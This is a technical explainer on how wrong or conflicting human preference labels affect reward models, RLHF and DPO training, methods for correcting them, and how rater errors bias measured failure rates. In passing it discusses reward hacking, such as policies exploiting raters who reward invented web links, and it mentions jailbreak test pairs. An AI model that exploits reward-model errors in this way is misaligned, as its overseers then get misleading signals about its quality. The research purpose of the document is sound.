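Other researchers have estimated how many of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong by looking for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the data in different random orders and averaged their margins for each pair. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a similar test, and Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels. Wu bases an estimate on the 63% agreement.

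| Estimate | How the researchers made it | What else it may include |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5% | The formula above, from 63% agreement | Close pairs and different standards |
| 10–15% (Wu) | Inferred from the same 63%, without a stated formula | Unclear |
| About 25% (Wang and colleagues, 2024) | Pairs whose label the average of ten reward models contradicts | Close pairs, minority tastes and the reward models' own mistakes |
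| 25% (*RLTHF*) | Pairs whose label a reward model contradicts | The same |
| 39% (Pan and colleagues) | Samples that Cleanlab flags | Good responses that lost and poor ones that won |

Three of the five figures are close to 25%, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. A perfect reward model would contradict 24.5% of the labels in the second imaginary dataset above, even though none of those labels was a mistake.

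The best evidence that many labels are wrong comes from comparing them with GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of labels in the 500 validation pairs where the ten reward models contradicted the label most strongly. It agreed with 54.4% where the reward models' margin between the two responses was near zero, and 95.6% where they supported the label most strongly. GPT-4 isn't a neutral judge, since language models may share preferences, but the pattern suggests that the clear mistakes are among the labels the reward models contradicted most strongly, and that the pairs with near-zero margins are toss-ups.

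Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on separate tenths of the data. The two tenths with the lowest margins produced reward models that did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels made them useful. This shows that the labels conflict with the rest of the dataset, but they may not be errors, because a minority of raters with consistently different tastes would produce the same result.

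Pan and colleagues' figure is the least comparable. They report 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF's training set, so they seem to have treated each response as a separate item. But a good response can lose to a better one, and its text alone doesn't show that it lost. Wu's 10–15% looks too low to explain all of the disagreement, because error rates in that range would produce agreement of 75–82%. It is more plausible as an estimate of outright mistakes, with close pairs accounting for the rest.

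### When mistakes change the order

The result about order depends on every label having the same chance of being flipped. In practice, raters make more mistakes on some responses than on others. Pan and colleagues call this instance-dependent noise.

Suppose that 90% of people would prefer response A to a standard answer if they judged carefully, and 80% would prefer response B to it. A is long and technical, so raters misjudge it 30% of the time, but they misjudge B only 5% of the time. The labels then favour A in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of its comparisons and B in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of its comparisons. A reward model trained on these labels scores B higher, although A is better and raters judged both correctly more often than not. A direct comparison of A and B might reveal the problem, but preference datasets include very few of the possible pairs.

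If most raters make the same mistake, even a direct comparison ranks the responses in the wrong order. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a likely case. Anthropic told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to score responses with links higher. Anthropic's reward model also made three confident mistakes on a separate test, all on pairs in which one response admitted ignorance and the other gave a sophisticated but misleading answer. The paper doesn't trace these mistakes to particular labels, though labels from raters who don't check facts would tend to cause them.

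One rater's habits can also affect a reward model. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of about 4% each. A habit that would be diluted among thousands of raters can influence the model when one person contributes thousands of labels.

### When raters apply different standards

The order can also change when every rater accurately reports a real preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had.

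Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information slightly annoys 80% of users, making a response 1 point less useful to them, but makes it 20 points more useful to the other 20%. Including it adds 3.2 points on average. But 80% of the labels favor the response without it, so the reward model scores the response with it 1.39 lower. A comparison records which response a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. The researchers prove that, because of this, no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone.

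They also prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model instead ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score that here is the average probability that people prefer a response to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with all pairs compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

The Borda count can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, even though most raters prefer A. Without C in the dataset, A would have scored highest, so the developers' choice of which responses to compare can decide which one wins.

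The theorem also confirms that equal random flips preserve the order of any number of responses, since they change an average of b into e + (1 − 2e)·b. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by average usefulness if hidden context affects all of them in the same random way. The ranking can go wrong when hidden context affects some responses differently from others, as the grant information does.

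HH-RLHF contains hidden context, because raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then tested the models on pairs containing a safe and a harmful response to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Matched raters on helpfulness |
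|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model scores the harmful response higher a quarter of the time, a compromise neither group of raters wanted. Better raters wouldn't fix this, because every label could already be correct by its rater's standard.

Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model's margin is often no smaller on pairs that divided raters, so it doesn't warn developers of the disagreement. They trained one reward model on the majority label for each pair in MultiPref and another on every individual label. The first gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where raters agreed and 0.80 where they diverged. The second model's averages were lower but also nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.66. In HelpSteer2, training on every label produced a small difference, with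 averages of 0.72 where raters agreed and 0.68 where they diverged. A reward model can reproduce a split on a new pair only if something in the text indicates that people will disagree.

### Swapping labels on purpose

To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu added more of them to HH-RLHF by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, chosen at random. Wu then trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five runs per condition) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters, three runs per condition), and tested them all on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

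Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average margin, and swapping 32.6% halved Gemma's. Accuracy changed much less. DeBERTa started at about 67% and lost 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, before falling to chance at 50%. It lost confidence instead of learning the reverse preferences, which fits the flip formula. It was confidently right on 39% of test pairs with no swaps and on almost none at 50% swaps, but the share it got confidently wrong didn't rise.

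The formula predicts that a margin halves at about 19% swaps if p is 0.9, and at 25% if the pair is close. DeBERTa's result is near that range, but Gemma's margin halves at a higher swap rate than the formula allows for any p. The formula assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, whereas Wu trained on the data only once. Gemma's figure also comes from a curve through five swap rates, none of them between 30% and 50%. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but two models with different designs can't establish that. In Shen and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, the 350-million-parameter model kept 88.6% of its accuracy, while the 7-billion-parameter model kept 78.9%.

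Wu's "clean" condition uses the original human labels, which the paper acknowledges contain mistakes. If 24.5% of those labels are wrong, swapping 16.3% of them raises the total error rate to about 33%, and swapping 32.6% raises it to about 41%. The rates don't add because some swaps correct a wrong label. The margins were therefore halved from a baseline that label noise had already reduced.

The test labels also contain mistakes, so measured accuracy understates the damage. If 24.5% of them are wrong, each point of real accuracy that a reward model loses lowers its measured accuracy by only about half a point. The measured loss of 0.9 points at 10% swaps would then be a real loss of about 1.8 points, and the 4.5-point loss at 30% would be nearly 9.

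A reward model's individual choices can also change while its accuracy stays stable. When 10% of the training labels were swapped, the model chose differently from one trained without swaps on 11% of test pairs, but the newly correct and newly incorrect choices were nearly equal in number. Some of that difference might appear between any two training runs, so the swaps may not account for all of it.

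Wu also reports that noisier reward models rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped. The paper's headline compares the 0.16 with a figure of 0.39 at 50% swapped, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation and the 0.16 is an ordinary one. The ordinary correlation at 50% was only 0.15.

In Wu's experiment, the damage depended on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins (the clear pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (the close pairs). Swapping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa's choices changed on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. If this holds in general, it is bad news, because raters contradict themselves most on close pairs.

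But the result is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model. Reversing every label on a close pair might lower the share favouring one response from 55% to 45%, while reversing a clear pair could lower it from 95% to 5%. The result also fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' finding that reversing the labels with the lowest margins *improved* reward models. Wu doesn't specify whether the "smallest" margins include pairs on which the reward model strongly contradicted the label, or which model's margins were used to rank the pairs. Someone should repeat the experiment before developers rely on the result.

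### Replacing labels with random ones

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested noise in labels that record how strongly a rater prefers one response over another. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). To add noise, they replaced some labels with a random draw from the seven levels rather than flipping them.

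Replacing a label with a random one does about half as much harm as flipping it, because the random label is right half the time. If a team replaces half its two-way labels at random, a quarter of all its labels end up wrong. Random replacement has the same effect on average on the seven-level scale, because three levels point the right way, three point the wrong way and one is a tie.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
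|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

RewardBench and RM-Bench are public tests of how often a reward model scores the better response higher. At an equivalent flip rate of 25%, the RewardBench score fell by 8.6 points. Wu measured losses of 2.5 to 4.5 points at 20–30% swaps, but allowing for mistakes in Wu's test labels raises them to roughly 5 to 9 points, so the two studies may not disagree. HelpSteer2 also starts with better labels, since several raters judged each response.

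Small differences in the table mean little. In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down. The RewardBench score varied between 80.8% and 84.6%, and was highest when they moved every label. The 3.9-point loss from replacing a quarter of the labels is about the same size as that range.

One-level moves did so little damage because they can turn a slight preference into a tie, but never into a preference for the other response, and moves in the two directions mostly cancel. The study calls this noise "systematic", although it chose the direction of each move at random. A rater who always added a level in favour of the longer response would make systematic errors, which would not cancel.

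## From a noisy reward model to the trained model, and what corrects it

A reward model can distort training even if its errors average zero, because training favours the highest-scoring responses, whose scores tend to be too high.

### Why the top-scoring response is usually overrated

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. That high score is usually due partly to the quality of the response and partly to the reward model overestimating it.

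Suppose the real quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model adds independent errors that also have a standard deviation of 1 point. Half the variance in the scores is then real, so only half of any response's lead over the average is expected to be real. The highest-scoring of 64 responses would score about 3.3 points above average but be only about 1.7 points better than average. With a perfect reward model, the highest-scoring response would be about 2.3 points better than average.

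Wrong labels widen this gap. Random flips shrink the real differences between scores, while the random error from a limited sample stays about the same size, so responses stay in the right order only when data is unlimited. The table assumes that flipping 25% of labels halves the real differences and flipping 50% removes them.

| Responses to choose from | Score, no flips | Real quality | Score, 25% flips | Real quality | Score, 50% flips | Real quality |
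|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0 |

With half the labels flipped, the scores are random, but the winning score still rises because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four.

Choosing from more responses never lowers quality in this example, but it can when errors follow a pattern. Suppose 2% of responses contain an invented web link, and the reward model learned from raters who didn't check links, so it scores these responses above all others. The best-scoring of 64 responses then has a 73% chance of containing an invented link.

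Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually, since each update makes high-scoring responses more common. It can also go further than best-of-64, because the language model can learn to write responses it almost never produced before training. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### Choosing the best of 64 with a noisy reward model

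Wu tested best-of-N sampling with the reward models trained on swapped HH-RLHF labels. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. For each reward model, Wu selected the highest-scoring response from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, then scored the selected responses with a reference reward model trained without swaps.

The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the reference score improved as the number of responses grew. With half the labels swapped, it didn't improve at all, so the reward model's choices were no better than random ones. Yet every reward model's own score kept rising. As the table above shows, that rise is guaranteed whatever the quality of the responses, so it isn't evidence of progress.

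The reference model was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, so its scores show how much the added swaps changed the reward models' choices, but not whether people would like the chosen responses. If the original labels led all the reward models to overrate long responses, choosing longer ones would count as an improvement. The test also can't reveal overestimation by the unswapped reward model, because that model is also the one scoring its choices. Detecting either problem would require people to rate the chosen responses.

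### Noise in full training runs

An older experiment avoids part of this problem by defining the right answer in advance. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of responses, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained a smaller language model on the resulting data with direct preference optimization (DPO). They then used the gold reward model to compare the smaller model's responses before and after this training. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition because it had supplied the original labels, although they were not human preferences.

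The trained model won more than half of the comparisons even with 45% of the labels wrong, so training still helped, but at 50% it won fewer than half. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40% the loss was 20–30 points. The flip formula suggests a reason, because the surviving signal is proportional to 1 − 2e, which falls by only a fifth between flip rates of 0% and 10% but loses all of its remaining value between 40% and 50%.

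Gao and colleagues tried purely random flips and two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs. All three did similar damage when the overall rate of wrong labels was the same. Wu found that swaps on close pairs are far more harmful, but Wu reversed *every* label on the selected pairs. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, no pair had more than a 50% chance of a wrong label, so labels were still right more often than wrong on average.

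The language model had only 770 million parameters, and later studies have varied the design rather than repeating it on a current model. Findings also differ on whether a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model helps. Gao and colleagues found that it didn't and that it sometimes hurt. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that DPO on unreliable comparisons needs a very strong penalty to avoid exploiting the errors, but that this penalty also prevents the large changes that would make training worthwhile. This difference may arise because random flips give training little to exploit, whereas an unreliable supervisor may repeat the same mistake.

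Real preference labels can disagree with a programmed reward more often than random labels would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the programmed reward on two simulated robot-hand datasets and found that they conflicted in 60% and 55% of pairs. The paper attributes its method's limited performance to these conflicts, which it calls noise. But careless raters would disagree with the reward at most about half the time, so a rate of 60% suggests that people were judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked.

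### Wrong answers instead of wrong preferences

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that gives a reward of 1 if a response matches a stored answer and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Unlike a wrong preference, a wrong stored answer is an error of fact, not taste. It also affects every response to that question, so the model loses the reward each time it answers correctly, and no other rater's label can offset the error.

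*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one dataset were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were merely written in a different format. The dataset had been used in one of several studies reporting that models learn nearly as well from wrong answers as from right ones.

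Researchers removed the problems with correct answers from a training set and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining 12,769. The model's accuracy on three groups of mathematics tests was 8.5–10% lower than after training on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

During this training, the average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers. The wrong answers were mistakes the original model had made, so it could easily produce them again. As in Wu's test, the reward was a poor measure of progress.

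Human mistakes in training data also made models less accurate. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. They tested all the models on a separately corrected benchmark, so errors in the test don't explain the gap.

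### Adjusting the loss for a known flip rate

Correcting labels by hand is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the training instead. Most of their tests on preferences and ratings use labels they flipped themselves. This lets them measure the damage, but real errors may follow other patterns.

If a team knows the flip rate e, it can replace the usual loss for each comparison with

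**corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)**

At a flip rate of 25%, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the recorded choice's loss minus 0.5 times the opposite choice's loss. Suppose A is the correct choice. The label is A in three out of four cases and B in the fourth. On average, the terms for B cancel, leaving the same loss for A that error-free labels would give.

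This correction works only on average. At a flip rate of 40%, the weights grow to 3 and −2, so each label adds a lot of random variation. The subtracted term also lets the loss fall without limit as the margin grows, so a flexible model can keep lowering its loss by memorizing its training labels.

A safer version, called forward correction, leaves the labels unchanged and adjusts the prediction. It replaces the reward model's probability P with e + (1 − 2e)P, the share of labels expected to favour the response after a fraction e are flipped. Training then fits this adjusted probability to the recorded labels.

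The measured gains from forward correction are small. Pan and colleagues tested it on three datasets with added label flips, using R², the share of variance in the correct labels that the reward model explains. Correction raised R² from 0.087 to 0.116 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.409 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.668 on PKU-SafeRLHF. When all labels are equally likely to flip, the correction mainly restores the size of the margins, and a developer can get much of the same effect by weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model. When some labels are more likely to flip than others, no single flip rate is correct for all of them.

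This assumption also failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments. They gave a correction of this type the true noise rates, which no real team would know, and it still didn't consistently beat ordinary training on either the mathematics problems or the database queries. The method treats errors as independent of the question, but a wrong stored answer is wrong every time the question comes up.

### Estimating flip rates from a small clean set

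A team with some trusted labels can instead estimate a separate flip rate for each item. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for labels that mark single responses as good or bad, not for comparisons. It estimates two rates for each response, μ for the chance that a good response was recorded as bad and ν for the chance that a bad one was recorded as good.

Training has three steps:

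- A small network guesses μ and ν for every response. The method uses them to undo the expected flips, replacing each recorded label (1 for good, 0 for bad) with (label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
- It then matches these recovered labels to the trusted ones at the lowest total cost, a technique called optimal transport. A match costs more if the labels differ or the texts differ in meaning. The network adjusts its guesses to reduce the cost.
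- Once the rates are settled, the reward model trains with a corrected loss. For a response recorded as good, it is [(1 − ν) × loss for "good" − μ × loss for "bad"] / (1 − μ − ν). For one recorded as bad, the roles are reversed.

If the estimated rates are right and μ + ν is below 1 for every response, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average. The method also needs trusted labels that are correct and cover similar responses. The researchers set aside 5% of each dataset's original labels as the trusted set and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied between responses. The table gives R² on unflipped test labels.

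| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss with one flip rate for all | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM (no trusted labels) | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The negative value means the uncorrected reward model did worse on HelpSteer than predicting the average label every time. Separate flip rates clearly helped, at least when the flips varied between responses. But the main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the trusted 5% alone, so it is hard to tell how much the noisy labels contributed.

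The gains carried over to reinforcement learning. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 0.665 when trained with an uncorrected reward model and 0.794 when trained with CleanRM. Safety may be a relatively easy case. In tests by Afsharrad and colleagues, reward models still scored 74–90% on RewardBench's safety questions in every noise condition except complete randomization.

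### Leaving out suspect labels

SelectiveRM, the earlier method from Pan and colleagues, needs no trusted labels. It also uses optimal transport, but it matches the recorded labels to the reward model's current predictions and leaves some labels unmatched. Each match has a penalty, which is low when the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. If a response is labelled "harmful" but the reward model scores similar responses as harmless, matching its label carries a high penalty. The method drops the labels with the highest penalties, trains on the rest, and repeats the matching as the predictions change.

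The team has to choose what share of labels to keep. The best share in the tests was roughly one minus the noise rate, so the team still needs some idea of that rate. In the researchers' own tests on artificially flipped labels, R² rose from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which were far larger gains than with forward correction. The gains after reinforcement learning were smaller. Qwen2.5-7B's HarmBench score rose from 0.727 to 0.745, as judged by another language model.

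SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar responses. Randomly flipped labels rarely do, so tests that use them favour the method. But if raters consistently reward invented links, their wrong labels agree with one another, and the method may drop the few labels from raters who checked the links.

Even simple filtering helps with only some kinds of error. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs with small margins, which helped when noise was concentrated on close pairs, even after they had removed more than half the data. Filtering didn't help when labels were flipped purely at random, because the remaining pairs contained the same share of errors. They took the margins from the gold reward model, which a real team wouldn't have.

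### Predicting a spread of rewards

The corrections so far change how training uses the labels. Another approach has the reward model predict a range of plausible scores instead of a single number. A common way to do this is to train several reward models and lower a response's score when they disagree, which makes a response less likely to get the highest score because of a chance overestimate.

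Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the spread into one reward model. It describes each response by a set of features whose strengths are random draws, never below zero, and the reward is the weighted sum of those strengths. The training loss has two parts:

**loss = average Bradley–Terry loss over the draws + η × distance from the prior**

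The prior is a starting assumption that most features and weights are close to zero, which penalizes larger values. A feature has to help predict preferences reliably enough to outweigh this penalty, and η sets how strong the penalty is.

The researchers flipped 10–40% of the labels in a training set of 40,000 comparisons. At 40%, their reward model beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by up to 16.7%. It also did better without added flips, with 74.2% accuracy against 68.8%, so not all of the advantage comes from handling wrong labels. Some may come from relying less on response length. On a test where the worse responses are deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score was 0.123 for their model and 0.488 for the ordinary one.

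The evidence from full training is weaker. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with this reward model won 50% of comparisons with its original version and lost 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and on average gave it 51% wins and 31% losses. Neither comparison includes a model trained with an ordinary reward model, so training of any kind might have produced the gain.

The paper also reports that average accuracy on eight standard tests rose from 62.83% to 74.98%. But the original model's eight listed scores average 67.5%, so the gain is about 7.5 points rather than 12. About two thirds of that gain comes from a single trivia test.

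### Estimating each rater's reliability

If several people rated the same items, a team can estimate who makes the most mistakes. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts from a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

- Estimate how often each rater gives each label when the correct label is A, and when it is B.
- Use those rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be correct, giving more influence to the more accurate raters.

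The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first chooses A, the others choose B, and both answers are equally common, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the method chooses A even though two of the three raters chose B.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapt this to DPO in a method called RGPO. They allow three labels (A, B and tie), drop pairs whose most likely label is a tie, and give the others a weight based on how strongly the reliable raters agree:

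**weight = ½ × [tanh(1 − H) + 1]**

H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote. It is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when the vote is evenly split. The weighting is mild. With four equally reliable raters, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if the vote is unanimous, 0.59 if it splits 3–1 and 0.50 if it splits evenly.

Their test used real disagreement between raters, unlike the tests with artificially flipped labels. MultiPref identifies its 227 raters, so the method can follow each person across items. The table shows how Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed after training on this data with different versions of DPO. Both benchmarks report how often a language model judge prefers the trained model's responses to those of an older GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for response length.

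| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the pairs raters felt least sure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The reliability estimates account for most of the gain, but they also raised the share of pairs dropped as ties from 12% to 29%. The gain could therefore come from removing contested pairs rather than from knowing which raters to trust. A control that dropped the same number of pairs based only on the vote split would test this.

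Across two datasets, two language models and three training methods, RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores and lowered four. Some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had failed badly. On HelpSteer2, one method reduced Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it only to 26.1%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first rating for an item as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. Gains on HelpSteer2 are therefore weak evidence that RGPO can identify reliable raters.

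*RE-PO* (2025) provides some independent support. It estimates a single reliability figure for each of MultiPref's 227 raters. With Llama-3-8B, its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score was 41.1%, against 36.7% for ordinary DPO. With Mistral-7B, it was 31.8%, against 28.8%. These gains are modest, but the method achieved them on labels from real raters.

These methods need raters who label some of the same items, so they can't be used on most datasets with one label per item. They also need enough labels from each rater. In MultiPref, most of the raters with the lowest estimated reliability had labelled very few items, so their low scores may reflect too little data rather than poor work.

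The method measures a rater's reliability by agreement with labels it inferred from the same raters. It assumes that each pair has a correct label and that raters make independent mistakes. But if most raters reward responses with broken links, a rater who checks the links will disagree with them and appear unreliable, so the method would give that rater's correct labels less weight.

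## How rater errors bias a measured failure rate

A safety evaluation counts labels, so every wrong label changes the measured failure rate, whereas in training thousands of other labels can dilute a wrong one. False alarms and missed failures rarely cancel out, because most models produce far more acceptable outputs than failures, which gives raters far more chances to raise a false alarm.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

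A rater's sensitivity is the probability that they flag a real failure, and their specificity is the probability that they pass an acceptable output. Suppose a rater with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 reads 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are real failures. On average, the rater flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 30 of the 990 acceptable outputs. The true failure rate is 1%, but the measured rate is 3.9%.

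In general,

**measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

The first term is the failures the rater catches and the second is the false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for the share of correct answers and work out where the bias changes sign. The measured rate is right only when misses and false alarms are equally numerous, which happens at

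**true rate = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]**

For this rater, that is 0.03/0.13, or about 23%.

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 11.7% |
| 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 46.5% |
| 80% | 72.6% |

If a rater wrongly marks 3% of acceptable outputs as failures, a model that never fails will have a measured failure rate of 3%. Having the same error rate on failures and acceptable outputs doesn't help much. A rater who is wrong about 5% of each would measure a true failure rate of 1% as 5.9%.

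### Why a larger test doesn't help

Testing more outputs makes the measured failure rate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias, because the formula doesn't include the number of outputs. With 1,000 outputs, the 95% margin of error around the biased rate of 3.9% is about 1.2 percentage points. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to about 0.12 points, but it is still centered on 3.9%.

Dividing the outputs among more raters, with one rater for each output, makes the measured failure rate depend less on which raters were hired, because the rate then reflects their average sensitivity and specificity. But it still includes the average rater's false alarms.

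Using different raters for two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose two raters both have a sensitivity of 0.90, but one has a specificity of 0.99 and the other 0.97. If the first rater grades a model with a true failure rate of 2%, the measured rate will be about 2.8%. If the second grades a model with a true failure rate of 1%, the measured rate will be about 3.9%. The model that fails twice as often gets the better score, even though both raters are right about 97% of the time or more.

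### When failures are rare

If the same rater, with a specificity of 0.97, grades both models, the measured rates rank them correctly but understate the difference. True rates of 1% and 2% become 3.9% and 4.7%, so a developer that halved its model's failure rate from 2% to 1% would report a reduction of only 18%.

If the rater has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the measured difference between their failure rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here that factor is 0.87, so a gap of 1 percentage point is measured as 0.87 points. For rare failures, subtracting the two rates is therefore safer than dividing them, because rater errors distort the ratio much more.

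Most of the individual flags are also wrong. Only 9 of the 39 in the example, or 23%, are real failures. Similarly, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calculates that only 25% of its strongest automated judge's warnings would be real if 1% of the cases contained an unsafe action, rising to 63% if 5% did. Both figures imply that the judge is about 33 times as likely to flag an unsafe case as a safe one, compared with 30 times for the rater in the example.

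Some of the events that matter most are far rarer than 1%. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a rate of 0.01%, a million messages contain 100 with such signs. A rater with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 would find 90 of them and raise about 30,000 false alarms. Even with a specificity of 99.99%, the rater would raise about 100 false alarms, slightly more than the number of messages correctly flagged.

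OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its announcement, comparing the task to testing for a rare disease and warning that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers. The warning also applies to the drop in undesired responses that OpenAI reports for sensitive conversations in everyday use, because a person or system has to identify those conversations first. If many of them are false alarms, the reported drop partly reflects how ChatGPT handles ordinary conversations. The announcement doesn't give the detection system's error rates, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect is.

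### Three raters and three voting rules

A team with three raters per output has to decide how many of them must object for the output to count as a failure. The table assumes independent raters, each with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97.

| Count a failure when | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | Apparent ratio | Flags that are real, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single rater objects | 3.9% | 4.7% | 1.2 | 23% |
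| Any of three objects | 9.6% | 10.6% | 1.1 | 10% |
| At least two of three object | 1.2% | 2.2% | 1.8 | 79% |
| All three object | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.0 | Over 99% |

A majority vote produces few false alarms because two raters seldom raise the same one by chance. The formula for a vote of three gives a false-alarm probability of about 0.3%, compared with 3% for one rater. The majority also catches 97% of real failures, a higher share than a single rater catches.

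Requiring unanimity misses 27% of failures but preserves the twofold difference almost exactly, because it produces hardly any false alarms and so lowers both rates by the same proportion.

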